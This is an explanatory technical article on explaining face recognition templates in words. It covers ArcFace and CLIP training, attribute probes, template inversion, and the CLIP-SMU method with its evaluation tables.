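# Explaining face recognition models in words with image-text contrastive models

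## What does a face recognition model compute, and what would count as explaining it?

A face recognition model, or face recogniser, is a neural network that turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, usually 512. Software compares two such lists to judge whether two photographs show the same person. Phones unlock this way, and border kiosks check travellers against their passports. The numbers have no labels, so nobody can look at the 200th entry and read off an age, a beard or a pair of glasses. Since 2025 several research groups have tried to attach words to the numbers using contrastive image-text models, which are pairs of networks that give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. To judge whether the resulting descriptions explain anything, we need to know what the recogniser computes and exactly what the words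 are meant to describe about it.

### From photograph to decision

Software first aligns the picture by finding a few landmarks on the face, then rotating, scaling and cropping so that the eyes and mouth always fall in about the same place. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical version, which uses five facial points and produces a colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels, or 37,632 numbers. An encoder, in this case a convolutional network of 50 or 100 layers, reduces these to 512 numbers. This output is the template, which much of the literature calls a face embedding. Two photographs of one person give similar but not identical templates, because lighting, pose, expression and age affect the picture.

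To compare templates *a* and *b*, the software computes their cosine similarity, the match score:

$$\text{match score}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two templates' corresponding entries. Dividing by the templates' lengths makes the score depend only on their directions. The score is 1 when the templates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The discarded length holds some information. In *AdaFace*, Kim, Jain and Liu (2022) found a correlation of 0.52 between a template's length and an automatic rating of image quality, over 1,534 training images.

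Scores for the same person fall well short of 1. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) measured scores on CFP, a collection of celebrity photographs that includes profile views. With the ArcFace recogniser, two pictures of one person scored 0.49 on average (standard deviation 0.17), and pictures of different people scored 0.08 (standard deviation 0.12). The two sets of scores overlap, so somebody has to choose a threshold at or above which the system declares a match.

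A threshold produces two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people whose score reaches the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between pictures of one person whose score falls below it. For every recogniser, raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. If the CFP scores followed bell curves, a threshold of 0.3 would accept about 3% of the different-person pairs and reject about 13% of the same-person pairs. At 0.4 the figures would be about 0.4% and 30%. These are rough estimates for difficult photographs.

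The right balance between false matches and false non-matches depends on the use. *A Tale of Two Errors*, an article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts unlocking a phone, where a false non-match only means the owner has to type a password, with a criminal search, where a false match can implicate an innocent person. The number of comparisons also matters. At a false match rate (FMR) of one in 10,000, a search through a million faces would produce about a hundred false matches. For logging in to online services, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require an FMR of one in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups and recommend a false non-match rate (FNMR) below 5%. They also require a single fixed threshold, on the grounds that changing it for each group is not feasible. With a fixed threshold, anything that shifts the scores of one group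 of people, or of people photographed in a particular way, changes the error rates for those people.

### What training rewards

The recogniser learns to separate people by assigning each training photograph to one of a fixed set of identities, a task it never performs in use. One collection that Deng and colleagues used has 5.8 million images of about 85,000 people. Each identity has a reference vector of 512 numbers, which training adjusts along with the encoder. Ordinary classification only requires a photograph's template to be slightly closer to its own identity's reference vector than to any other. Recognising strangers requires more, because each stranger's templates must form a tight group even though the network never saw that person in training.

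Margin-based training makes the task artificially harder. Let θ<sub>y</sub> be the angle between a template and the reference vector of the right person, and θ<sub>j</sub> the angle to the vector of person *j*. The ArcFace loss for one photograph is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

where the margin *m* is 0.5 radians, or nearly 29 degrees, and the scale *s* is 64. The formula treats the template as if it lay 29 degrees further from the right answer than it does.

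A template might be 60 degrees from its own reference vector and 80 degrees from that of the nearest stranger. Without the margin, the scaled cosines are 32 for the right person and about 11 for the stranger, so the loss is practically zero. With the margin, the right person's value drops to 1.5 and the loss rises to about 9.6. Training therefore keeps moving the template towards its own reference vector. At 30 degrees, the right person's value is back above 33 and the loss is again practically zero. Deng and colleagues report that the angles between templates and their own reference vectors start near 90 degrees and end near 30.

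Other methods vary the penalty. CosFace, an older method, subtracts a constant from the cosine instead of adding one to the angle. AdaFace, by Kim and colleagues, adapts the margin to image quality, which it estimates from the template's length. It gives more weight to hard cases among sharp pictures and to easy cases among poor ones, because some pictures are too degraded to identify. Kim and colleagues warn that a model will lower the loss on those pictures by picking up on clothing colour or image resolution. Any feature that separates the identities in the training set lowers the loss, including glasses if one person wears the same pair in every training photograph.

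After training, the engineers discard the reference vectors and keep the encoder. The identity labels don't describe hair or age, and nothing in the loss assigns a meaning to any axis of the template. The individual entries matter little, because applying the same rotation to all templates and reference vectors changes the entries but not the angles between the vectors, so the loss and all match scores stay the same. For example, the two-dimensional templates (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6. A quarter turn makes them (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), whose cosine is also 0.6.

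In practice, training does not treat all choices of axes equally, because the last layer of Deng and colleagues' network normalises each entry separately. This may favour some orientations over others, but it does not give the axes any meaning. The template can still be informative even though its entries have no names. Information about glasses, for example, could lie along a direction to which all 512 entries contribute a little, and finding that direction requires an outside source of meaning.

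### How CLIP connects pictures and phrases

CLIP is one such source. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and its text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders so that the vectors for a picture and its paired text point in similar directions.

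It does this in batches. From *N* pairs, CLIP computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text, *N* × *N* values in all, of which only the *N* on the diagonal belong to real pairs. It then divides each cosine by a number τ, the temperature:

$$S_{ij}=\frac{\cos(I_i,T_j)}{\tau}$$

Cosines differ by small amounts, and a low temperature stretches the differences. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07, which multiplies the cosines by about 14, and let training adjust it, with a cap of 100 on the multiplier. The loss is a symmetric cross-entropy. One half asks, for each image, how much probability falls on its own text; the other half asks the same for each text and its image:

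$$L=\frac12\left[-\frac1N\sum_i\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ij}}}\;-\;\frac1N\sum_i\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ji}}}\right]$$

A batch of two shows the working. Suppose that the scaled similarities are these:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 2 | 6 |

With a multiplier of 20, these similarities would come from cosines of 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.30. Image 1 scores 2 points higher with its own text than with the other, which gives its own text a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.127. For image 2 the gap is 4 points and the loss is 0.018, so the mean image-to-text loss is 0.073. Down the columns, each text scores 3 points higher with its own image, and the mean text-to-image loss is 0.049. The total loss is the average of the two means, 0.061. If all four similarities were equal, the loss would be 0.693, the value for guessing between two options.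 Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, for which guessing gives a loss of about 10.4.

A phrase can then serve as a classifier without further training. To test a portrait for glasses, one encodes two opposed descriptions and picks the one whose vector has the higher cosine with the image vector. Rubab and colleagues, for example, use "a person wearing eyeglasses" and "a person without eyeglasses". If the cosines are 0.27 and 0.24 and the multiplier is 100, the first description gets a probability of 95%. The difference between the two text vectors is a direction in CLIP's space, and the result depends on which side of a dividing plane the image vector falls. Radford and colleagues accordingly describe the text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier from words. On ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories of objects, their best model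 reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training examples.

The wording of the phrase affects the result. A label alone can be ambiguous (in ImageNet, "crane" can mean a machine or a bird), and pictures on the web rarely come with just one word of text. Putting each label into the sentence "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 such sentences added 3.5 more.

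Training also gives no fixed meaning to a single cosine, because adding the same amount to every value in the table above would change none of the losses. A cosine of 0.27 for "eyeglasses" is high or low only in comparison with the cosines for other phrases or other pictures. When a test offers two phrases, one of them scores higher even if neither describes the picture.

### Why equal length is not enough

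The cosine between an ArcFace template and CLIP's text vector for "a person wearing eyeglasses" is meaningless, even though it can be computed when both vectors have 512 entries, as they do with the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. The rotation argument applies to CLIP as well, because rotating all image and text vectors together leaves its loss unchanged. Training the two models separately therefore does nothing to align their orientations, and entry 17 of one vector does not correspond to entry 17 of the other.

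Rubab and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. They ranked the photographs by their similarity to 22 descriptions and measured the ranking by mean average precision, which is 1 when all the matching photographs come first. CLIP's own image vectors scored 0.555. Raw face templates compared with the same text vectors scored 0.200, and templates multiplied by a random matrix scored 0.202, both at chance level for these queries. To describe a template in words, a researcher has to either retrain the text encoder to suit the recogniser or fit a function that maps templates into CLIP's space.

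Running CLIP's image encoder on the photograph and reporting the result avoids the difficulty, but the explanation then leaves out the recogniser. CLIP's image encoder captures a good deal about identity. Bhat and Jain (2023), in *Face Recognition in the age of CLIP & Billion image datasets*, searched for each CelebA photograph's nearest neighbour in the collection. With the best CLIP model, the neighbour was the same person in 80.95% of cases, against 87.61% for an ordinary face recognition library. CLIP therefore recognises faces fairly well, but a description based on its output need not hold for the model that made the match.

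### Four claims about a pair of glasses

The older way to explain an image model is a heat map, which colours the regions of the picture that most influenced the output. A bright patch around the eyes shows where the influence came from. It leaves open whether the frame of the glasses, the eyebrows or the shape of the eyes was responsible, and words are meant to fill that gap by saying what. Suppose, then, that a method returns the word "eyeglasses" for a face. It could be making any of four claims:

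1. The photograph shows eyeglasses.
2. The template holds the information that the photograph shows eyeglasses.
3. The match score depends on that information.
4. Identified parts of the network compute that information in a known way.

Anyone can check the claim about the photograph by looking at it. Checking the claim about the template requires an experiment that tests whether templates alone can be used to distinguish people with glasses from people without, on faces that were not used to build the test. The test may fail even when the glasses are plainly visible, because the encoder may have filtered them out. It may also succeed for an indirect reason. If older people in the collection wear glasses more often, a template that contains only information about age will allow better guesses than chance. A description can also be wrong about the photograph but right about the template. If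 heavy eyebrows move a template to where those of glasses-wearers usually lie, "eyeglasses" correctly describes the template's position, but a reader who checks it against the photograph will count it as a mistake.

A template can contain information that hardly affects the match score. The score is a sum of contributions, one for each direction in a set of perpendicular directions. For example, in templates of length 1, one direction might record glasses perfectly, with a value of +0.1 for every face with glasses and −0.1 for every face without. A simple classifier could then detect glasses without error. Yet this direction adds only 0.01 to the score when both faces have glasses and subtracts 0.01 when only one does, a difference of 0.02. With a threshold of 0.3, losing 0.02 would change the decision for a pair scoring 0.31 but not for a pair scoring 0.49. A claim about the match therefore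 requires evidence about scores, and a claim about a particular decision also requires the distance to the threshold.

Greg Fiumara, the fingerprint researcher who wrote NIST's article, had a case of this kind at an airport. A border kiosk would not accept his face, and he got through only at a corner kiosk that better blocked the light reflecting off his shaved head. The word "bald" would have correctly described his photograph, and very likely his template too, if the system made one. He could not have learned from either fact whether the shaved head, the glare or something else caused the refusal. To find out, he would have had to change one factor, hold the rest constant and see whether the result changed.

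The claim about the network's parts needs still more evidence. Researchers would have to identify, for example, units in an early layer that respond to the edges of a frame, a later unit that combines them, and the path from that unit to the template, and then show that disabling the unit removes the information. Studying templates alone cannot establish this, since two networks with quite different internals could in principle produce the same templates. In the face recognition literature, however, claims about "internal mechanisms" often mean only that the template contains an attribute. *Interpreting Face Recognition Templates using Natural Language Descriptions*, by Manojlovska, Ramachandra and colleagues, uses the phrase in this sense for CLIP-SMU, a method of describing templates with a text encoder.

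## What facial information does a template hold besides identity?

A description of a template can be right only if the template holds the information described. Researchers were already testing for such information before CLIP, mainly by training small classifiers on templates and by turning templates back into pictures. Their results suggest which words could accurately describe a template.

### How a probe works

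A probe is a small classifier that predicts an attribute from a template. To test for eyeglasses, a researcher runs a labelled collection of photographs through the recogniser, stores the templates and leaves the recogniser unchanged from then on. The simplest probe computes

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot t+b)}}$$

where *t* is the template, *w* is a list of 512 weights, *b* is a constant and *p* is the estimated probability of glasses. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, until *p* is high for faces with glasses and low for the others. The weights form a direction in template space, to which all 512 entries can contribute.

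The researcher then tests the probe on people whose photographs were not used to train it, because otherwise the probe could learn where one person's templates lie and repeat that person's label. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faces with the attribute and the accuracy on faces without it. If 6% of the photographs show glasses, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 94% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

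If a probe for glasses succeeds, the templates hold information correlated with glasses, but further controls are needed to rule out a related trait such as age. A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the classifier may have been too simple or had too few examples. Manojlovska and colleagues later used probes as a reference for CLIP-SMU.

### Which attributes probes can predict

*Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) tested 113 attribute labels on templates from two recognisers that are now old, ArcFace and the earlier FaceNet, which outputs 128 numbers. Forty labels came from CelebA, which has over 200,000 photographs of more than 10,000 celebrities, and 73 came from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which has about 13,000 photographs of more than 5,000 people. Some attributes, such as "male" and "eyeglasses", appear in both lists, so there are fewer than 113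 distinct attributes. The study used 70% of the people in each collection for training and 30% for testing.

Terhörst and colleagues used a small neural network as their probe, with one shared layer and a separate branch for each attribute. To estimate its confidence, they ran it 100 times on each template, each time with a random half of its units switched off. They counted it as confident when the predictions were high and agreed with one another. They called an attribute easily predictable if balanced accuracy exceeded 90% on all test faces, and predictable if it exceeded 90% only on the half of faces with the most confident predictions. They found 39 attributes easily predictable, 35 predictable and 39 hardly predictable.

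Some of the CelebA results, as balanced accuracy on all test faces, were these:

| Attribute | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Eyeglasses | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Bald | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| Wearing hat | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Young | 85.5% | 83.6% |
| Smiling | 80.1% | 71.7% |
| Mouth slightly open | 74.5% | 67.5% |
| Pointy nose | 71.7% | 69.3% |
| Narrow eyes | 66.5% | 60.7% |

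Sex, hair colour, beards and accessories could be predicted well from the templates. Skin, the mouth and the conditions of the photograph, such as blur and lighting, were predicted poorly, and face shape, eyes and nose were mostly in between. Terhörst and colleagues found this surprising, because a recogniser should depend on the shape of the face and ignore features a person can change.

The totals overstate how many attributes are easy to predict from ArcFace's templates, because an attribute counted as easy if FaceNet's templates passed the mark, even where ArcFace's did not. ArcFace passes on ten of the 13 easy attributes in CelebA. The gap is much wider on LFW, where the label "Asian" reached 95.5% with FaceNet and 66.2% with ArcFace. Terhörst and colleagues attribute this to more complex patterns in ArcFace's templates and to a shortage of training data, since they had discarded about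 half of the LFW labels as unreliable. For "goatee", 20 positive examples remained for training.

Correlations between labels inflate some of the scores. Hardly any men in CelebA wear lipstick, so a probe for lipstick can score well by detecting sex. The label "attractive woman" was easy to predict in LFW, and Terhörst and colleagues attribute this to its correlation with accessories.

The layers before the template also hold information about attributes. Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, trained probes on the hidden layers of networks built for face identification. A single hidden-layer output could predict gender, eyeglasses or a hat with over 96% accuracy, less than 3 percentage points below networks trained for those attributes. This is compatible with the template's entries having no names, because the rotation argument applies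 to the template and not to the units inside the network.

### How attributes arrange the templates

Probing tests whether an attribute can be read from a template, but gives little information about how much the attribute shapes the embedding space overall. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) studied this using distances in that space, and included newer recognisers. It compared FaceNet, two versions of ArcFace, AdaFace and SphereFaceR on a cleaned subset of CelebA with 1,965 people and about 30 photographs of each.

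For each attribute, they took at most one photograph per person from each group, such as faces with and without glasses. They measured the distances between templates within a group and across the two groups. If glasses had no effect on where different people's templates lie, both sets of distances would have the same distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 60% of the pairs within a group are closer than some distance, but only 45% of the pairs across groups are, the gap at that distance is 0.15. A value of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap.

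Most of the 40 attributes changed the distances by more than chance could explain. But all the statistics were well below 1, so no attribute splits the templates into separate clusters the way identity does. FaceNet's values were higher than ArcFace's, which is consistent with probes performing better on FaceNet. The two recognisers ranked the attributes similarly.

Leroy and colleagues also used entropy to measure how much each attribute varies between photographs of the same person. For a man who is bald in all his pictures and smiles in half of them, "bald" has zero entropy and "smiling" has the maximum. Attributes with low entropy affected the distances most, with rank correlations from −0.57 to −0.66 across the five recognisers.

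This partly explains the surprise in the older survey. Hair colour, baldness and beards can change, but in a collection of celebrity photographs they usually stay the same for each person, so they help to tell people apart. Probes did worse on smiles and open mouths, which differ from picture to picture. Narrow eyes and pointed noses are exceptions, because they are stable but still hard to predict. Vague labels may be part of the reason, since people disagree more about a pointed nose than about a hat.

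A different measurement concerns changes within one person's photographs. Leroy and colleagues used GAN-Control, an image generator with separate controls for pose, age, hair colour, illumination and expression, to make pictures of 40 synthetic people in which only one attribute changed at a time. They added simple edits of brightness, hue and image quality. Each small change moves the template a little, and they recorded the direction of the movement as a vector *v* of length 1. For two templates *e* and *e′* of the same synthetic person, no further apart than a chosen distance ε, they defined the invariance energy of an attribute as

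$$\mathcal{E}(\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,1-v(e)\cdot v(e')\,\right]$$

If turning the head always moves nearby templates in the same direction, the energy is 0 and the recogniser is sensitive to head angle. If the movements are at right angles on average, the energy is 1. When a network has learned to ignore an attribute, changing that attribute should move templates in no consistent direction.

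Two experiments tested whether energy is higher for information that a network ignores. In the first, a toy network learned to sort points using two useful inputs and four useless ones, and the useless inputs had clearly higher energy in 30 training runs. The second experiment trained ArcFace and AdaFace further on synthetic faces in which a single attribute varied, so that they would learn to ignore it. For every attribute, the energy was highest in the version trained to ignore it.

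Among the original recognisers (FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace), FaceNet had the lowest energies throughout. All three were most invariant to low-level properties such as contrast and illumination, and most sensitive to head angle and age. The measure is designed to exclude the size of each movement, so a tiny shift in a constant direction counts as high sensitivity even if it hardly changes a match score.

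### Why identity training keeps other traits

Stable traits survive partly as a matter of logic. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, give the argument. Suppose that the template *R* determines the identity *Y*, and that each identity has one fixed value of a trait *C*, such as gender. Then the template also determines the trait, and the uncertainty that remains about it is zero:

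$$H(C\mid R)=0$$

A template that held no information about the trait would need *H*(*C* | *R*) = *H*(*C*), which is above zero whenever people differ in the trait. Such a template could not also identify everyone perfectly, so removing the trait completely must reduce recognition accuracy somewhat. Öztürk and colleagues built a linear filter for ArcFace templates that reduced the best attacker's accuracy in predicting gender to at most 52.5%, close to guessing. The filtered templates still matched 82.4% of same-person pairs at a low false match rate, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method. *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) examined three published schemes that transform templates to protect them and found that all three leaked traits of this kind.

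The logical argument does not explain why probes work on strangers. A recogniser could scatter men and women at random over the space, with each person's templates in a tight group. Anyone with a list of known people could still look up their sex, but a probe would do no better than chance on new faces. Leroy and colleagues point out that any such arrangement would satisfy the training objective as long as the groups were far enough apart. But real recognisers clearly separate faces by sex, and Leroy and colleagues attribute this to the combined effect of the data, the architecture and the way training starts and proceeds. The likely reason is that the encoder computes every template with the same weights. A visual feature that helps separate one pair of people, such as a heavy brow, will separate many other pairs too, and people who share it end up somewhat closer together.

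Templates retain some temporary traits because training puts little pressure on the model to remove the last of them once the loss is nearly zero. Leroy and colleagues tested the larger ArcFace model on LFW and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.71 between the templates of two photographs of the same person. Perfect invariance would give 1, so the templates could still vary with traits such as a smile or a turned head.

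Training on identity reduces the other information in a template, but at different speeds. *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?* (2019) followed two networks that were trained first on photographs of objects and then on identity. Information about the sideways angle of the head fell much faster than information about age and sex, and at the end age was the most strongly expressed of the three. Leroy and colleagues found high sensitivity to head angle, which is consistent with this decline if head angle has a small effect in a constant direction. Expression survives too, as Colón, Castillo and O'Toole (2021) state in the title of *Facial expression is retained in deep networks trained for face identification*.

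### Turning templates back into pictures

Template inversion reconstructs a face image from a template, which shows what the template contains without a list of attributes. One approach searches for an image whose template matches the given one. Another trains a decoder, a separate network that turns a template into a picture. Much of this work comes from security research, where an attacker only needs a picture that the recogniser accepts as the right person, so the picture may show a different pose or expression from the original.

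In *Deep Face Decoder*, Križaj, Plesh and colleagues (2024) study recognisers with a decoder of the same name, which aims to reproduce the original photograph from its template. They trained it on VGGFace2, a collection of 3.31 million photographs of 9,131 people, and kept the recogniser fixed. The loss compares the pixel values and edges of the output and the original, as well as the activations they produce in another network, both for the whole picture and for the central part of the face. They left out adversarial training, which rewards a decoder for realistic pictures, because it can add convincing detail that does not come from the template.

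Pictures decoded from ArcFace templates still showed pose, lighting, expression and eyeglasses. Templates from VGG-16, an older type of network, also preserved much of the background, but a 50-layer residual network (ResNet) discarded most of it.

Križaj and colleagues could correct for some changes to the photograph by transforming the template. They fitted a linear function from the templates of shrunken faces to the templates of the same faces at normal size. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the VGG recogniser accepted 79.2% of same-person pairs in LFW, but only 31.4% when one picture in each pair was at half size. Applying the function to the templates raised this to 48.3%. For the ResNet, the three figures were 99.3%, 88.9% and 94.0%. The size of the face in the picture therefore affects the template in a way that a linear function can partly reverse.

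Part of a decoded picture still comes from the decoder itself. When Križaj and colleagues covered the eyes with a plain block, every decoder produced glasses, and a block over the mouth usually became an open or smiling mouth. They interpret this as evidence that recognisers place unfamiliar pictures among the templates of ordinary faces. That is plausible, but the decoders were trained only on photographs of real faces and might produce glasses for any unusual template close to those of ordinary faces.

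### Finding directions that change one thing

With a decoder, researchers can move a template along a direction and see how the picture changes. Plesh, Križaj and colleagues (2024) did this with the Deep Face Decoder in *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*. They studied three recognisers: a VGG-16, a ResNet trained by ordinary classification and a ResNet trained with ArcFace. They used three methods to find the directions.

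**Blending regions.** They pasted the nose of one person onto the face of another, for all combinations of 163 portraits, which makes 26,406 pictures. For each receiving face they subtracted the average template over all the noses it had received, so that mostly the effect of the nose remained. Principal component analysis then found the perpendicular directions along which these remainders varied most. For a direction *v*, the altered template is

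$$t'=t+\alpha\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where α sets the size of the step. The three leading directions for the nose appeared to change its length, the prominence of the bridge and its width. Around the eyes they changed shadowed or sunken eyes, eyebrow thickness and iris colour. In the lower face the strongest direction concerned facial hair, ahead of cheekbones and the distance from nose to mouth. Plesh and colleagues see a risk of misidentification in this, because men often change their beards. Their experiment measures how much beards move the template, though, and not how many match decisions they change.

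To add a smile to a person's template, researchers subtracted the average template of neutral faces from the average template of smiling faces, then added the difference to that person's template. This method requires photographs that differ in little besides expression or pose, so they used Multi-PIE, a laboratory collection of more than 750,000 pictures of 337 people. Adding the differences for pose turned the head in the decoded image with few side effects in the two recognisers without ArcFace, and more weakly in the one with it. Expressions were also least clear with ArcFace.

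**Linear regression** fits a linear formula that predicts a label, such as the angle of the head, from the template. The formula's coefficients then give a direction in which to move the template. This worked for pose in only one of the three recognisers. The average templates for successive head angles lie along a horseshoe-shaped curve, which a single straight direction cannot follow. More generally, the direction that best predicts an attribute can differ from the direction in which that attribute moves templates. For example, if glasses move templates equally along two axes, but age causes large variation along one of them, the best predictor relies mainly on the other axis. Moving a template along the predictor's direction then reproduces only part of the effect of glasses.

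### Where the names come from

Probes, averages and regression all need labels. CelebA has labels for 40 attributes, and these methods cannot find others, such as a scar, freckles or a yellow tint in the picture, until someone labels enough photographs to train on. Blending needs no attribute labels, but it does not name the directions it finds, so a person has to look at the decoded pictures and choose the names. Plesh and colleagues call this step a subjective visual analysis, and their figures for the blended regions all show the same face. The choice of name can matter because sunken eyes are a feature of the face, while shadowed eyes may be the result of make-up or a lamp overhead. The decoded picture does not show which of these the direction stands for.

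## Can a text encoder be trained to describe templates?

A text encoder could supply the missing names, because it turns any phrase into a direction. But the directions from CLIP's text encoder belong to CLIP's space and have no meaning in the space of a face recogniser's templates. Manojlovska and colleagues presented CLIP-SMU (CLIP-based Symbolic Face Recognition Model Understanding) at a computer vision workshop in 2025. It retrains the text encoder until its vectors fit the templates, and leaves the recogniser unchanged.

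### Which model each version describes

CLIP-SMU comes in four versions:

| Version | Image encoder | Text encoder | Model it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained CLIP | CLIP's own | CLIP's own, unchanged | CLIP |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | CLIP's own, frozen | Fine-tuned | CLIP |
| Text on AdaFace | AdaFace, frozen | Fine-tuned | AdaFace |
| Text on SwinFace | SwinFace, frozen | Fine-tuned | SwinFace |

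A frozen encoder's weights stay fixed during training. The two versions with CLIP's image encoder contain no face recogniser, so they can only describe how CLIP represents the photograph. Manojlovska and colleagues call CLIP's image vectors "face templates" as well, so it is easy to mistake these versions' scores for results about face recognition.

Fine-tuning for AdaFace and SwinFace starts from CLIP's text encoder and applies CLIP's contrastive loss to batches of 64 captioned photographs, with templates replacing CLIP's image vectors. The score for an attribute such as "male" is then the cosine between a new template and the text vector for that phrase.

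CLIP-SMU therefore works much like the probe, except that the text encoder produces the 512 weights from the phrase. Manojlovska and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the same frozen recognisers: a single layer that predicts all attributes at once, and a separate classifier for each attribute. The text scores are hard to interpret without comparing them to the results of these probes.

### Labels that come from another recogniser

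The photographs come from VGGFace2. About 3.1 million pictures of 8,631 people were available for training and about 160,000 pictures of 500 other people for testing. The captions come from the MAAD-Face labels, which mark each of 47 attributes as present, absent or undefined in the same photographs.

Classifiers, not people, labeled the millions of pictures. In *MAAD-Face*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) trained these classifiers on the existing labels of CelebA and LFW and applied them to VGGFace2. The classifiers took FaceNet templates as input rather than photographs. They left a label undefined when their confidence fell below a threshold, which happened for about a fifth of all labels. An attribute was kept only if its confident predictions were more than 90% accurate on test faces from the original collection and covered at least half of VGGFace2.

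CLIP-SMU is thus trained and scored on labels produced by probes on the templates of another recogniser, FaceNet. This favours attributes that FaceNet's templates reveal clearly, and it removes many of the faces on which those templates are ambiguous. A high score for CLIP-SMU means that its answers agree with the FaceNet-based classifiers. Answers that agree are usually, but not always, true of the photograph.

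How often MAAD-Face's labels differ from what people see in the photographs depends on the attribute. Three people checked 50 positive and 50 negative examples for each attribute and agreed with 91% of the labels, compared with 85% for CelebA and 72% for LFW. Agreement was 99% for "male" and 95% for "smiling". It was 90% for "eyeglasses", but the evaluators saw no glasses in a fifth of the photographs labelled as showing them. Agreement was only 69% for "round face" and 68% for "brown eyes", and the evaluators confirmed just 44% of the photographs labelled as showing brown eyes. Terhörst and colleagues advise treating these figures as rough indicators because they are based on three people's opinions and a tiny share of the labels.

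### One photograph for each caption

Manojlovska and colleagues turned the labels into captions by filling in the template "A photo of a … face with …" with each photograph's attributes. Many photographs share the same attributes and would get the same caption. The contrastive loss cannot handle these duplicates, because it treats all but one of the captions in a batch as wrong for a given photograph.

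If two photographs in a batch of two have identical captions, the two text vectors are the same, so each photograph has the same cosine with both captions. The probability of its own caption is then 0.5 and the loss is 0.693, the value for guessing, however good the encoder is. When captions are matched to photographs instead, the shared text vector can't be closer to photograph 1 for one caption and closer to photograph 2 for the other. The average loss is lowest when the vector is equally similar to both photographs, and it is again 0.693. Training would therefore penalise the text encoder for a description that is correct for both photographs.

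Manojlovska and colleagues therefore kept only one photograph for each distinct caption. They had already lost about 10% of the photographs because face detection software failed on them. The caption filter kept roughly a tenth of the rest, about 260,000 for training and 15,000 for testing.

Keeping only one photograph per caption solves the problem of exact duplicates but probably distorts the data. If 3,000 photographs show the same common combination of attributes and one shows a very rare combination, each combination now has one example. Unusual faces count for far more than they do in the original collection, and wrong labels probably do too. A photograph of a woman mistakenly labelled "goatee" has a caption that few other pictures share, so it is likely to be kept, while most of the correctly labelled photographs like it are removed. The test set went through the same filter, so the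 scores apply to an unrepresentative selection of faces.

Near-duplicate captions also remain. A batch might contain the caption "young man with black hair" and a photograph of a different young man with black hair who is smiling. The caption is true of the second man, but the loss counts it as wrong because his photograph has its own, longer caption. Training then rewards whatever distinguishes the captions in a batch, which is not quite the same as learning what each word means. A loss that accepted several correct captions for one photograph would have made the filter unnecessary.

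Finally, the text encoder learned from long lists of attributes but was tested on short phrases with a single attribute each. The training captions were long lists because no other kind of caption could yield 260,000 distinct ones.

The probes needed no filter, because each label is a separate yes-or-no question and any number of photographs can share the same answer. For "male", Manojlovska and colleagues report about 1.8 million positive and 1.2 million negative training examples, and repeated 600,000 of the negative ones to balance the two. The probes learned from more than ten times as many photographs as the text encoder, which may explain part of their lead.

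### How well the words fit the templates

The results are AUC values. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen face with the attribute gets a higher score than a randomly chosen face without it. A value of 1 means every face with the attribute ranks above every face without it, and random scores would give 0.5.

Suppose three women have cosines of 0.25, 0.22 and 0.20 with the text vector for "female", and three men have cosines of 0.24, 0.23 and 0.21. They form nine pairs of a woman and a man. The first woman scores higher than all three men, the second scores higher than one, and the third scores higher than none, so the AUC is 4/9, or 0.44. The word "female" fits the men slightly better than the women here.

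The table shows ten of the 20 attributes that Manojlovska and colleagues tested, with the scores of the separate probes, and the average over all 20:

| Attribute | Untrained CLIP | Fine-tuned CLIP | Text on AdaFace | AdaFace probe | Text on SwinFace | SwinFace probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Young | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
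| Senior | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Asian | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Bald | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Moustache | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Round face | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Brown eyes | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Smiling | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
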